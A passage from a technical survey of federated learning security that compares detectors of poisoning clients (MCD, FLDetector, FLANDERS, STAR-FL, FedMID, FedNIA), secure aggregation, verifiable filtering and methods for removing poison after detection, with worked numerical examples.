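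The group repeated each experiment ten times and compared MCD with the PCA method and with UMAP, another way of reducing vectors to two dimensions. These are the average numbers of malicious clients that each method found:

| Malicious clients among 20 | MCD, VagueGAN | PCA, VagueGAN | UMAP, VagueGAN | PCA, label flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.7 |
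| 4 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 5.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 5.3 |

MCD is clearly better against VagueGAN, but detection counts are hard to judge without knowing how many honest clients each method flagged. With six malicious clients, the model reached 87.9% accuracy with MCD, close to the 88.0% without an attack, so MCD probably didn't exclude many honest clients. However, losing a few honest clients barely lowers accuracy on IID data.

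These tests also don't show how MCD treats honest clients with repetitive data. A security camera that films the same empty corridor might well have a small footprint too. Non-IID data could also spread the honest clients' centroids far enough apart to hide a shifted one.

### What happens before the first verdict

MCD produces its first detection result at round 80 of a 200-round run. By then the server has averaged in about 400 updates. With four malicious clients among 20, about 80 of those updates are poisoned, and about 72% of the rounds include at least one malicious client.

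In the published runs, MCD found the malicious clients at the first check, and the model then had 120 rounds of mostly clean training to recover. The model's final accuracy therefore doesn't reflect how bad it was at round 79. MCD would not have protected a company that used the model while it was still training, or that stopped training early.

MCD's fixed schedule puts its second and last check at round 160, so it never examines a client that starts poisoning after that. In the experiments with flipped labels, late poison does the most lasting damage. A client that switches to poisoned data halfway through a period is also harder to classify, since its footprint mixes points from genuine and poisoned training and may be an ordinary size.

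A shorter period might have been enough for VagueGAN. The gap between the footprints is so wide that five points per client would probably show most of it, allowing an earlier first verdict, at about round 20. But because participation is random, about one client in eleven would have trained at most twice by then, leaving too few points for a footprint to be much use.

### Why varied poison removes the footprint clue

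The parameter vectors of a client using VagueGAN stay close together from round to round because its generated images are similar. Each training step uses the average gradient of a batch of B images. If the gradients of single images have variance s², the batch average has variance of about s²/B. Similar images have similar gradients, so s² is small and the client's update depends little on which images fall in which batch.

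In the worked example, the malicious footprints average 1.14, about a fifth of the baseline. If batch noise were the only source of spread, s² would have to be about 24 times smaller for the VagueGAN images than for real ones. This estimate is rough because the footprint also includes the movement of the global model, which all clients share.

PCDM raises s² again. The client still reuses one fixed set of images, but those images vary about as much as real ones, so its updates scatter about as much as an honest client's. In Sun and colleagues' PCA plots, VagueGAN's updates sat inside the honest cluster but covered a much smaller area than PCDM's.

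MCD can then use only the centroid. PCDM must still shift the average gradient away from its clean value to do harm, and averaging a client's points into a centroid removes much of the noise that hides this shift. With 100 clients and 20 per round, an 80-round period gives about 16 points per client. Sun and colleagues found that MCD fails against PCDM, which suggests that the remaining shift is small along the two directions MCD keeps. It could be larger along directions that PCA discards, so a detector that averages whole updates over time might still find it.

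An attacker doesn't necessarily need a diffusion model to make its updates vary more from round to round. According to the paper on MCD, the method works when the attacker keeps using the same VagueGAN model but may fail if the attacker varies the model's settings. Retraining the generator every few rounds might be enough. Mixing in genuine images would probably also help, although it would dilute the poison.

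### Predicting each client's next update

FLDetector compares each client with a prediction from that client's own history. The idea is that an honest client's gradient changes in a predictable way when the global model moves:

predicted gradient = previous gradient + H × (new global model − previous global model)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of curvatures. The server estimates it from recent global models and model updates using a standard approximation called L-BFGS. The server then measures how far each client's real update is from the prediction, averages this error over several rounds, and flags clients with large averages.

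A model with one parameter shows what this test can and can't catch. Suppose that a client's error is (c/2) × (x − p)², where p is the value that fits its data best and c is the curvature. Its gradient is then c × (x − p). Let the global model move from 0 to 0.3, and let the server's estimate of the curvature be 2 for everyone:

| Client | Gradient at 0 | Predicted at 0.3 | Actual at 0.3 | Prediction error |
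|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest (c = 2, p = 1) | −2.0 | −1.4 | −1.4 | 0 |
| Honest, unusual data (c = 4, p = 1) | −4.0 | −3.4 | −2.8 | 0.6 |
| Poisons in every round (c = 2, p = 3) | −6.0 | −5.4 | −5.4 | 0 |
| Switches to poison (p changes from 1 to 3) | −2.0 | −1.4 | −5.4 | 4.0 |

FLDetector easily catches the client that switches, at least in the round when it switches. It can't catch the steady poisoner, because that client's gradients are perfectly predictable, though three times as large as the ordinary honest client's. Besides the client that switches, only an honest client has a prediction error. Real training adds batch noise to all four rows, and a client with VagueGAN's repetitive images would have less of this noise than an honest client, so it might look unusually trustworthy.

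FLDetector was designed for model poisoning, where an attacker may recalculate its update from scratch in every round. Even there, it often failed to identify malicious clients accurately in later tests reported in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024), which attributes the failures to non-IID data. According to *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025), existing detectors in general often flag honest clients by mistake, especially when targeted and untargeted attacks happen together.

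### Forecasting with FLANDERS

Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues, in *Securing Federated Learning against Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks*, propose a filter called FLANDERS that forecasts all the clients' parameters together. The server arranges one round's parameter vectors as the columns of a matrix Θ, with one column per client, and assumes that

Θ(t) ≈ A × Θ(t−1) × B

The matrix A describes how the parameters influence each other from one round to the next, and B does the same for the clients. The server fits both matrices to recent rounds by solving for A with B held fixed, then for B with A held fixed, and repeating. Each client's score is the distance between its real vector and the forecast, and the server averages only the k clients with the lowest scores. Because A would be enormous for a real network, the researchers forecast only 500 randomly chosen parameters.

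If a client has no recent history, FLANDERS scores it by its distance from the current global model. If the server flags a client, it replaces that client's vector in the record with an earlier one or with the global model, which keeps the poison out of later forecasts. FLANDERS doesn't ban clients, so one that returns to honest training can rejoin the average.

Gabrielli and colleagues tested FLANDERS with 100 clients and non-IID data for 50 rounds. With 20% of clients malicious, it found every malicious client with no false alarms under three of four attacks, on all four image datasets. Under the fourth attack, which searches for the update that moves the average furthest from where it would otherwise be, FLANDERS caught only 13% of malicious clients on the digit and clothing datasets and 58% on CIFAR-10, but all of them on CIFAR-100. With 80% of clients malicious, it caught all of them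 under every attack. FLDetector did no better than guessing, with detection rates of about 20% when 20% of clients were malicious and 80% when 80% were.

The comparison put FLDetector at a disadvantage because the researchers drew a new random set of malicious clients in each round. FLDetector averages its evidence over several rounds, so it works best if the attackers stay the same. The results also depend on knowing the number of attackers, which a real server wouldn't know. In every test, the share of flagged clients that were malicious equals the share of malicious clients that were flagged, which happens only if the filter flags exactly as many clients as there are attackers.

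A more basic obstacle to detecting realistic poison is that the method depends on honest training being more predictable than an attack. Gabrielli and colleagues compared one honest client with one malicious client over 50 rounds, and this held for all four attacks. But each attack altered the client's parameters after training. A data poisoner runs ordinary training on a fixed dataset, so there is no obvious reason its parameters should be harder to forecast than an honest client's.

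How well the anomaly scores separate malicious clients from honest ones depends on the attack. In a smaller test on digits, malicious clients had an average score of 211 under a random-noise attack, while honest clients averaged 1.2. Under the attack that FLANDERS handled worst, the averages were 0.64 and 0.54. Poison designed to keep the parameters looking ordinary would presumably produce scores closer to the second pair.

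An attacker can also exploit the forecast. Gabrielli and colleagues gave the malicious clients the same forecasting method and let them send the forecast values in place of their trained ones. When the attackers knew which parameters the server examined, accuracy was lower with FLANDERS than with plain averaging, at 65% versus 78% on digits and 10% versus 25% on CIFAR-10. The fake values were closer to the forecast than honestly trained ones, so the filter was more likely to keep them. When the attackers had to guess the parameters, FLANDERS lowered accuracy by only 1 or 2 points. A client that controls only its data can't copy a forecast, but the result shows that a client with predictable updates may still be malicious.

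Client sampling also weakens FLANDERS. All 100 clients took part in every round of the main tests. If the server instead draws a fifth of the clients at random and forecasts from the previous round alone, about four in five of them will have no forecast. FLANDERS then scores those clients only by how far they moved from the global model, which is the length of their update. Gabrielli and colleagues accept that FLANDERS suits groups of organisations better than phones.

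### Comparing across clients and time in STAR-FL

A detector can also combine comparisons between clients with comparisons over time. *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Spatial-temporal Analysis of Local Model Updates* does this by clustering the updates in each round and using momentum, a running average of past updates, to anticipate the behaviour of clients that change over time. Tabassum and Wu (2026), in *STAR-FL*, apply a similar idea to backdoors. Their method has three parts:

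- **Comparison between clients.** The server reduces the updates of the network's last layer to two dimensions with PCA and splits them into two clusters. It suspects the cluster whose members are more alike, since attackers with the same backdoor share a goal.
- **Comparison with the client's past.** The server keeps a moving average of each client's updates and computes its cosine similarity to the new update. Most clients should have high similarities, and the server suspects the smaller group with low ones.
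- **A sign rule.** For each parameter, the server counts how many of the remaining updates are positive and how many are negative. If the difference is at most 3 or 4, it reverses the change to that parameter.

The paper is inconsistent about how the two comparisons combine. The text describes removing clients that both comparisons flag, but the published algorithm removes any client that either one flags. If each comparison wrongly flags 5% of honest clients and the two are independent, the rule in the text removes 0.25% of honest clients and the algorithm removes almost 10%.

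In the experiments, 20 clients held the data and half of them trained in each round. Malicious clients added a plus sign to the images of one class and changed the labels. With 30% of clients malicious, the results were, in percent:

| Dataset | Trigger success, plain averaging | Trigger success, STAR-FL | Accuracy, plain averaging | Accuracy, STAR-FL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 100 | 3.6 | 92.3 | 90.0 |
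| CIFAR-10 | 77.5 | 4.1 | 78.1 | 72.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.0 | 7.0 | 59.3 | 53.6 |

STAR-FL nearly eliminated the backdoor but lowered accuracy by 2 to 6 points. The best of the other defences, a rule that also adjusts for disagreement between signs, still let the trigger work on 21 to 49% of images.

It is harder to tell whether the client histories contributed much. In the Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 tests, malicious clients poisoned their data only in every third round, so their behaviour kept changing in a way that a comparison with past rounds can detect. The CIFAR-100 attackers poisoned every round but also scaled up their updates. In a further test by Tabassum and Wu, attackers poisoned every round, used several triggers and added noise to their updates. The triggers worked on only 3.4% of Fashion-MNIST images and 4.3% of CIFAR-10 images, which is encouraging, but the added noise makes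 this model poisoning as well.

Tabassum and Wu also tried the parts separately with 10% of clients malicious. This is how often the trigger worked, in percent:

| Parts in use | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison between clients | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| Comparison with the client's past | 1.9 | 6.5 |
| Both comparisons | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| Sign rule only | 1.3 | 4.7 |
| All three | 2.3 | 3.2 |

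Each part alone works almost as well as the whole method. Some of the attack's remaining success is probably ordinary error, because even a clean model sometimes mistakes a sandal for a sneaker. The sign rule needs no history, and it gave the best result on clothing. It also seems to cause most of the loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 78.0% with the two comparisons together and fell to 74.6% when the sign rule was added.

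Results were worse on non-IID data. When 30% of clients were malicious and the data was divided by the more uneven of two splits, the trigger worked on 20% of clothing images and 13% of CIFAR-10 images, and CIFAR-10 accuracy was 43%. The sign rule may be partly responsible, since honest clients with different data often produce changes in different directions.

STAR-FL's tests all use triggers and wrong labels. Its comparison between clients would catch PCDM only if the malicious updates were unusually alike, and its comparison with earlier rounds would catch it only if those updates changed from round to round. The published description of PCDM gives no strong reason to expect either.

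### How soon each method can decide

| Method | Earliest verdict on a client | What it flags | Attacks in the main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCD | Round 80, as tested | An unusual average position or footprint | Data poisoning |
| FLDetector | After several rounds of history | Updates that differ from the prediction | Model poisoning |
| FLANDERS | Round 2, if the client also trained in round 1 | The largest distances from the forecast | Model poisoning |
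| STAR-FL | Round 1 by comparison with others, or the client's second round by comparison with its past | Updates that are too alike, or unlike the client's own past | Backdoors |

FLANDERS and STAR-FL can classify a client much earlier than MCD can, but this helps only if the attack is obvious. If poison shifts a client's score by half a standard deviation, two observations give a detection rate of 17% at a 5% false alarm rate. Detecting such poison reliably takes more observations or a more informative score, whichever method is used.

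A server can save some time if, instead of waiting for a fixed period, it keeps a running total of the evidence on each client and stops as soon as the total is convincing either way. For the half-deviation shift, a standard sequential test has the same 72% detection rate and 5% false alarm rate as the 20-score test. It needs about 13 scores on average from a malicious client and 8 from an honest one. These figures assume that the server knows how large the shift will be, so the real saving would be smaller.

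Even 13 observations may take too long to collect. In the earlier example, where honest training removes 5% of the attack effect per round, damage became visible in round 14. If ten hospitals all train in every round, the server would have enough observations to judge each one at about the time the damage appeared. If each client trains in only one round out of five, collecting 13 observations takes about 65 rounds.

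Phones typically take part at most once, so the server may never see enough rounds from one to judge it. An attacker can also abandon a fake account once its record looks suspicious and open another. Client histories are therefore mainly useful in small federations with known members, where a single malicious client also has the most influence.

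## Tests of behaviour, encrypted updates and repair after late detection

A server can also run each client's model and compare how the models behave, which may reveal poison that measuring distances between parameter vectors would miss. However, these tests usually require access to the individual models, which many systems hide from the server for privacy. If a test detects the poison only after many rounds, the server still has to remove it from the global model.

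### Similar parameters, different behaviour

A small network has one input, x, and two hidden units. The first unit computes max(0, x), the second computes max(0, −x), and the output is 2 times the first plus 5 times the second. The parameter vector is (1, −1, 2, 5). Swapping the two units gives (−1, 1, 5, 2), which is a Euclidean distance of 5.1 from the original vector but produces the same output for every input.

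A small change in the parameters can also cause a large change in the output. Suppose a unit has 10,000 inputs, each either 1 or −1, and it multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. Changing every weight by 0.01 moves the parameter vector by a distance of 1. If the changes have random signs, the output typically changes by about 1. If each change has the same sign as its input, the output changes by 100.

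Han and colleagues designed FedMID to address these two problems. Whole units probably don't swap places often within a round, because all clients start from the same global model. The second problem is more serious, since an attacker can do a lot of damage with small, coordinated changes to many weights.

FedMID compares models by their internal responses to random noise, so the server needs no real data:

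1. The server generates a few hundred noise images and runs every client's model on them.
2. At each layer, it measures how far apart the model's responses to each pair of images are. Swapping units doesn't affect these distances.
3. It compares the clients' tables of distances and gives each client an anomaly score, which is the median difference from the other clients.
4. It rescales the scores within each layer, so that layers with large numbers don't dominate, and averages them over the layers.
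5. It gives full weight to the more normal half of the clients, reduces the weight of the others and always excludes the most abnormal one.

The last step means that the server loses an honest client in every round without an attacker.

In the main tests, four of the 20 clients were malicious, and ten clients trained in each round on non-IID data. The table shows, in percent, how often a backdoor worked and how accurate the model was under a separate attack with random labels. FedCPA, an earlier method by members of the same group, compares which parameters matter most in each model.

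| Aggregation | Backdoor, CIFAR-10 | Backdoor, CIFAR-100 | Backdoor, TinyImageNet | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 50.9 | 48.1 | 96.1 | 67.8 | 42.6 |
| Multi-Krum | 40.4 | 0.6 | 19.0 | 72.8 | 47.3 |
| FLTrust | 43.4 | 44.1 | 96.3 | 65.6 | 39.7 |
| FedCPA | 18.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 74.9 | 42.9 |
| FedMID | 11.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 74.8 | 48.1 |

FedMID did best overall, and the backdoor's 11.8% success rate on CIFAR-10 may be close to the lowest possible if the test included images that already belonged to the attacker's chosen class. But FedCPA, which uses only parameters, stopped the backdoor about as well on two of the three datasets, which suggests that parameters can reveal more than simple distances do. FedMID was also less effective on very uneven data, where the backdoor worked on 22% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 57% under plain averaging.

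Han and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about FedMID and trained their models to respond to noise as the global model does. With random labels, this attack lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from 74.8% to 70.5% and had little effect on two of the other three datasets. A client that controls only its data couldn't add this goal to its training.

Hallaji, Razavi-Far and Saif (2025), in *FedNIA*, also use noise, but they compare each client with the global model instead of with the other clients. The server runs the global model on 100 noise inputs and records the average activation of every unit. It then trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, on these activations. If the autoencoder reconstructs a client's activations poorly, the client's model is behaving unusually. The server excludes every client whose error is above

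average error + 2 × standard deviation of the errors

The global model is fixed before the clients send their results, so the clients can't manipulate the reference within a round. But if realistic poison has shifted the global model over many earlier rounds, the reference has shifted too.

The threshold also limits how many attackers the server can catch. In a simple example, every honest client has an error of 0 and every malicious one an error of 1. With five malicious clients among 50, the threshold is 0.7 and the server excludes all five. With ten, the threshold is exactly 1.0 and the server excludes none, even though the errors separate the two groups completely. Whatever the errors are, this rule excludes less than a fifth of the clients, while up to 30% were malicious in the PCDM experiments.

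Hallaji and colleagues tested FedNIA with 50 clients, up to 20% of them malicious, on handwritten characters, clothing and CIFAR-10. They report that it ranked first against every type of attack, but its leads over the geometric median for backdoors and over FLAME for flipped labels were not statistically significant. The attack closest to realistic poison altered the images and kept the correct labels. FedNIA held up well against it, but on handwritten characters the differences between methods were smaller than for other attacks. The researchers leave stronger adaptive attackers and extremely unbalanced data to future work.

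### Testing models on real data

A server that has some clean images of its own can test each client's model on them and see directly whether it mistakes dogs for cats, which random noise can't show. FLTrust instead uses such data to compute a trusted update, which it compares with the clients' updates. It did poorly in Han and colleagues' tests, perhaps because they gave the server only 100 images. TinyImageNet has 200 classes, so at least half of them had no image. Hallaji and colleagues add that a fixed test set can become outdated as the clients' data change.

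The server can also ask other clients to do the testing. In *Shielding Collaborative Learning* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2019), the server averages the updates in small groups and sends each group's model to several clients outside the group. These clients test the model on their own data and report only a pass or fail for each class, which prevents a malicious tester from inflating a score. With three testers, one complaint halves the group's weight and two remove the group from the average.

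Suppose that 10 of 100 clients are malicious, and that the server picks three testers for each group of ten at random from the other 90 clients. If the group contains one malicious client, the chance that all three testers are malicious is only about 0.07%. False complaints are a bigger problem, because a group of ten honest clients has about a 30% chance of getting at least one malicious tester, who can halve the group's weight by lying.

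With non-IID data, a client may have no examples of some classes. Zhao and colleagues therefore have clients tell the server which classes they have enough examples of, so that it can choose suitable testers. These reports reveal something about the clients' data. So do the group models, especially if the groups are small, so the server adds noise to them. Larger groups protect privacy better but also dilute poisoned updates. Sending each of ten 3.67 MB group models to three clients for testing also uses 110 MB of bandwidth per round.

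The main attacks in these experiments used wrong labels and scaled-up updates, which can cause a large, immediate drop in accuracy. Realistic poison is much harder to catch by testing accuracy. PCDM lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by 4.6 points after 200 rounds with 30% of clients malicious, so its effect in a single round is probably tiny. A client with 500 test images measures an accuracy of 76% with a standard error of about 1.9 points. Testing the old and new models on the same images would reduce this error, but perhaps not enough to detect such a small change. Testers also can't find a backdoor if they have no images that trigger it.

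### Masked updates

Secure aggregation lets the server learn the sum of the clients' updates but not the individual ones. A common approach is for each pair of clients to agree on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Take the first entry of the three updates in the toy example at the start, ignoring the different amounts of data. A and B share the number 5, A and C share 2, and B and C share 9:

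| Client | True value | Masks | Value sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | +5, +2 | 7.3 |
| B | 0.4 | −5, +9 | 4.4 |
| C | −0.3 | −2, −9 | −11.3 |
| Sum | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

The masks cancel, so the server gets the correct sum, but it can no longer identify C as the outlier. If A and C had swapped their true values and the masks had been different, the server could have received the same three numbers. Real systems also make the numbers wrap around at a fixed limit, so each masked value looks completely random.

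When the server sees only the sum of the updates, it can't run Multi-Krum, SignGuard, MCD or the other tests on individual vectors. FedMID and FedNIA don't work either, because the server has no individual models to run. It can still test the global model, and it could test group models like those of Zhao and colleagues if it used a separate secure sum for each group.

Cryptography can in principle provide both secrecy and filtering. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) lists several systems that do this. BREA and ByzSecAgg run tests similar to Multi-Krum on hidden updates, ShieldFL computes cosine similarities on encrypted ones, and SEAR uses protected hardware. But distances and comparisons take a lot of computation on encrypted data. Even a perfect implementation would filter no better than the test it runs, and Multi-Krum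 is a weak test for realistic poison.

### Proving that the server filtered honestly

Clients normally have to trust that the server applied its filter correctly, and a dishonest server could drop honest clients or change the result. Lesaignoux and colleagues' own system, from September 2026, addresses this by having the server prove that it followed the rules, without revealing any client's update to other clients or outside auditors. The server itself still sees every update, so the system doesn't remove the conflict between secure aggregation and detection.

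Each client scales its update to length 1 and publishes a commitment to every entry and to the update's original length. Nobody can read a value from its commitment, and the client can't change the value later. The client sends the actual values to the server, which adds up the scaled updates to get a reference. The server keeps each update whose cosine similarity to the reference is at least a public threshold, and averages the updates it keeps at their original lengths.

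Finally, the server publishes a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces others that a calculation is correct without showing them the numbers. Divisions and square roots are costly to prove, so the system replaces the similarity test with two simpler conditions:

(r · u)² ≥ T² × ‖r‖² and r · u ≥ 0

These are equivalent to the original test when T is positive, because u has length 1. The proof also hides which clients the server rejected, so attackers get less feedback for crafting updates that barely pass the test.

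Across three datasets, six attacks and malicious shares of 10 to 40%, the system's accuracy averaged 2.7 points below its level without an attack. The loss was 1.8 points with the same group's earlier filter, which is too complex to prove efficiently, and 2.8 points with the median of each parameter. The system therefore loses about one point more than the earlier filter in exchange for verification. Five of the six attacks were model poisoning and the sixth used random labels, so the tests don't show how the system handles realistic poison.

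Lesaignoux and colleagues estimate these times for a single round on a large cloud server:

| Parameters | Clients | Time to create the proof | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 108 seconds | 9 seconds |
| 1 million | 100 | 147 seconds | 86 seconds |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 359 seconds | 84 seconds |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 30 minutes | 14 minutes |

The estimates look rough, because they rise by only a third for ten times as many parameters, when proving should take much longer. If they are right, the proofs alone would add about eight hours to 200 rounds with a million parameters and 100 clients. If the server might collude with a client, each client must also prove that it scaled its update correctly, which takes about 156 seconds per round for a million parameters. That may be acceptable for a few hospitals but not for phones.

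### Removing poison after a late verdict

Excluding a malicious client stops new poison but leaves the old poison in the global model. The simplest response is to keep training with the remaining clients. If honest training removes 5% of the attack effect per round and the poison adds 0.1 per round, as in the earlier example, the effect is about 1.97 by round 80, when MCD produces its first result. Honest training then needs another 59 rounds to bring it below 0.1. The effect never fades in directions that honest training does not change.

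Rolling back means restoring a global model from before the attack. It needs little storage, since a model with five million weights takes up about 20 MB. But the round in which the attack began is usually unknown (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022, *FedRecover*). Restoring the model from round 10 in the example leaves an effect of 0.8. If a client has sent poisoned updates since round 1, as in the VagueGAN and PCDM attacks, the only clean model is the untrained one.

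The server could then train again from scratch without the malicious clients, which removes their poison completely but makes the honest clients repeat all their training. Subtracting the malicious clients' stored updates from the final model would take less computation, but it wouldn't give the same result. Honest clients trained on the poisoned model in every round after the first malicious update, so their own updates would have been different without the attack.

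FedRecover estimates what those updates would have been. During normal training, the server stores the global model and every client's update in each round. After it identifies the malicious clients, it starts again from a fresh model and replays the rounds without them, using

estimated gradient = stored gradient + H × (recovered model − stored model)

FLDetector predicts updates in the same way, and H is again an estimate of the client's Hessian. With real networks, H is only approximate and the errors build up over the rounds. FedRecover therefore collects real updates from the clients in the first few rounds, at regular intervals after that, whenever an estimate contains an unusually large entry, and in the last few rounds. It also uses a separate H for each client. When Cao and colleagues instead used one H for all clients, as FLDetector does, the recovered model was sometimes little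 better than random guessing.

In one test with handwritten digits and 40 malicious clients, a backdoor worked every time before the repair. Both FedRecover and training from scratch reduced its success rate to 1%, with an ordinary error rate of 7%. FedRecover reduced the clients' computing and communication by 88% on average. It also matched training from scratch when the detector had made some mistakes, but neither method removes the poison of a client that the detector missed. FedRecover's theoretical guarantee assumes that the error has a single minimum, which isn't true of deep networks.

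The storage needed depends heavily on the number of clients and rounds. For a model with five million weights, 20 clients per round and 200 rounds produce about 80 GB of updates. With 5,000 phones per round and 10,000 rounds, the same model would produce about a million GB. Storing updates also conflicts with secure aggregation and with McMahan and colleagues' advice to discard them after use.

In FL-WBC, honest clients repair the model during their normal training, so the method needs no stored updates or list of malicious clients. After each step, the client compares each weight's movement with its movement in the previous step. A small change suggests that the error is nearly flat in that direction, where an attack's effect can survive. The client adds random noise only to those weights. It has to keep two earlier copies of the model to do this.

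Sun, Li and colleagues tested FL-WBC against model poisoning with mislabelled images. In each attacked round, five of the ten clients were malicious. When the attacker targeted one image, the researchers counted the attack as removed once the model's confidence in the wrong answer fell below 50%. This took one round on IID data and at most five on non-IID data, and reduced ordinary accuracy by less than 5 points. Removing the effect within two rounds on non-IID data reduced accuracy by up to 15 points. When the median of each parameter was used instead, with no added noise, the effect lasted more than ten rounds.

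Adding noise only to targeted weights reduces accuracy much less than adding it to all of them. FL-WBC, which targets the noise, removed the effect of ten mislabelled images in one round and lost less than 3 points of accuracy on IID data and 10 points on non-IID data. Methods based on differential privacy, which add noise to all the weights, lost more than 9 and 40 points for the same result.

FL-WBC suits an occasional backdoor better than realistic poison that lowers overall accuracy. Such poison mostly can't lie in directions where the loss is flat, and FL-WBC's noise can itself lower accuracy by up to 5 points, which could be as much as the 4.6 points lost to PCDM on CIFAR-10. The noise also doesn't stop malicious clients from adding more poison in the next round.

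The options differ mainly in what the server has to know and keep:

| Repair | What the server must know | What it must store | Work for honest clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue training | Who is malicious | Nothing extra | Normal training |
| Roll back | Who is malicious and when the attack began | Earlier global models | Repeat the rounds since then |
| Train from scratch | Who is malicious | Nothing extra | Repeat every round |
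| FedRecover | Who is malicious | All global models and updates | About an eighth of retraining in one test |
| FL-WBC | Nothing | Nothing extra | Normal training with added noise |

Ten hospitals that discover a dishonest member may do best to retrain from scratch if they have the computing resources, because retraining doesn't rely on estimates or on knowing when the attack began. FedRecover is more useful when retraining would take too much computation and the server has kept the updates. A phone network with secure aggregation can't use FedRecover or any repair that depends on identifying malicious clients from their individual updates. It can still roll back to an earlier model if a test of the global model shows when the damage began, or ask its clients to run FL-WBC.
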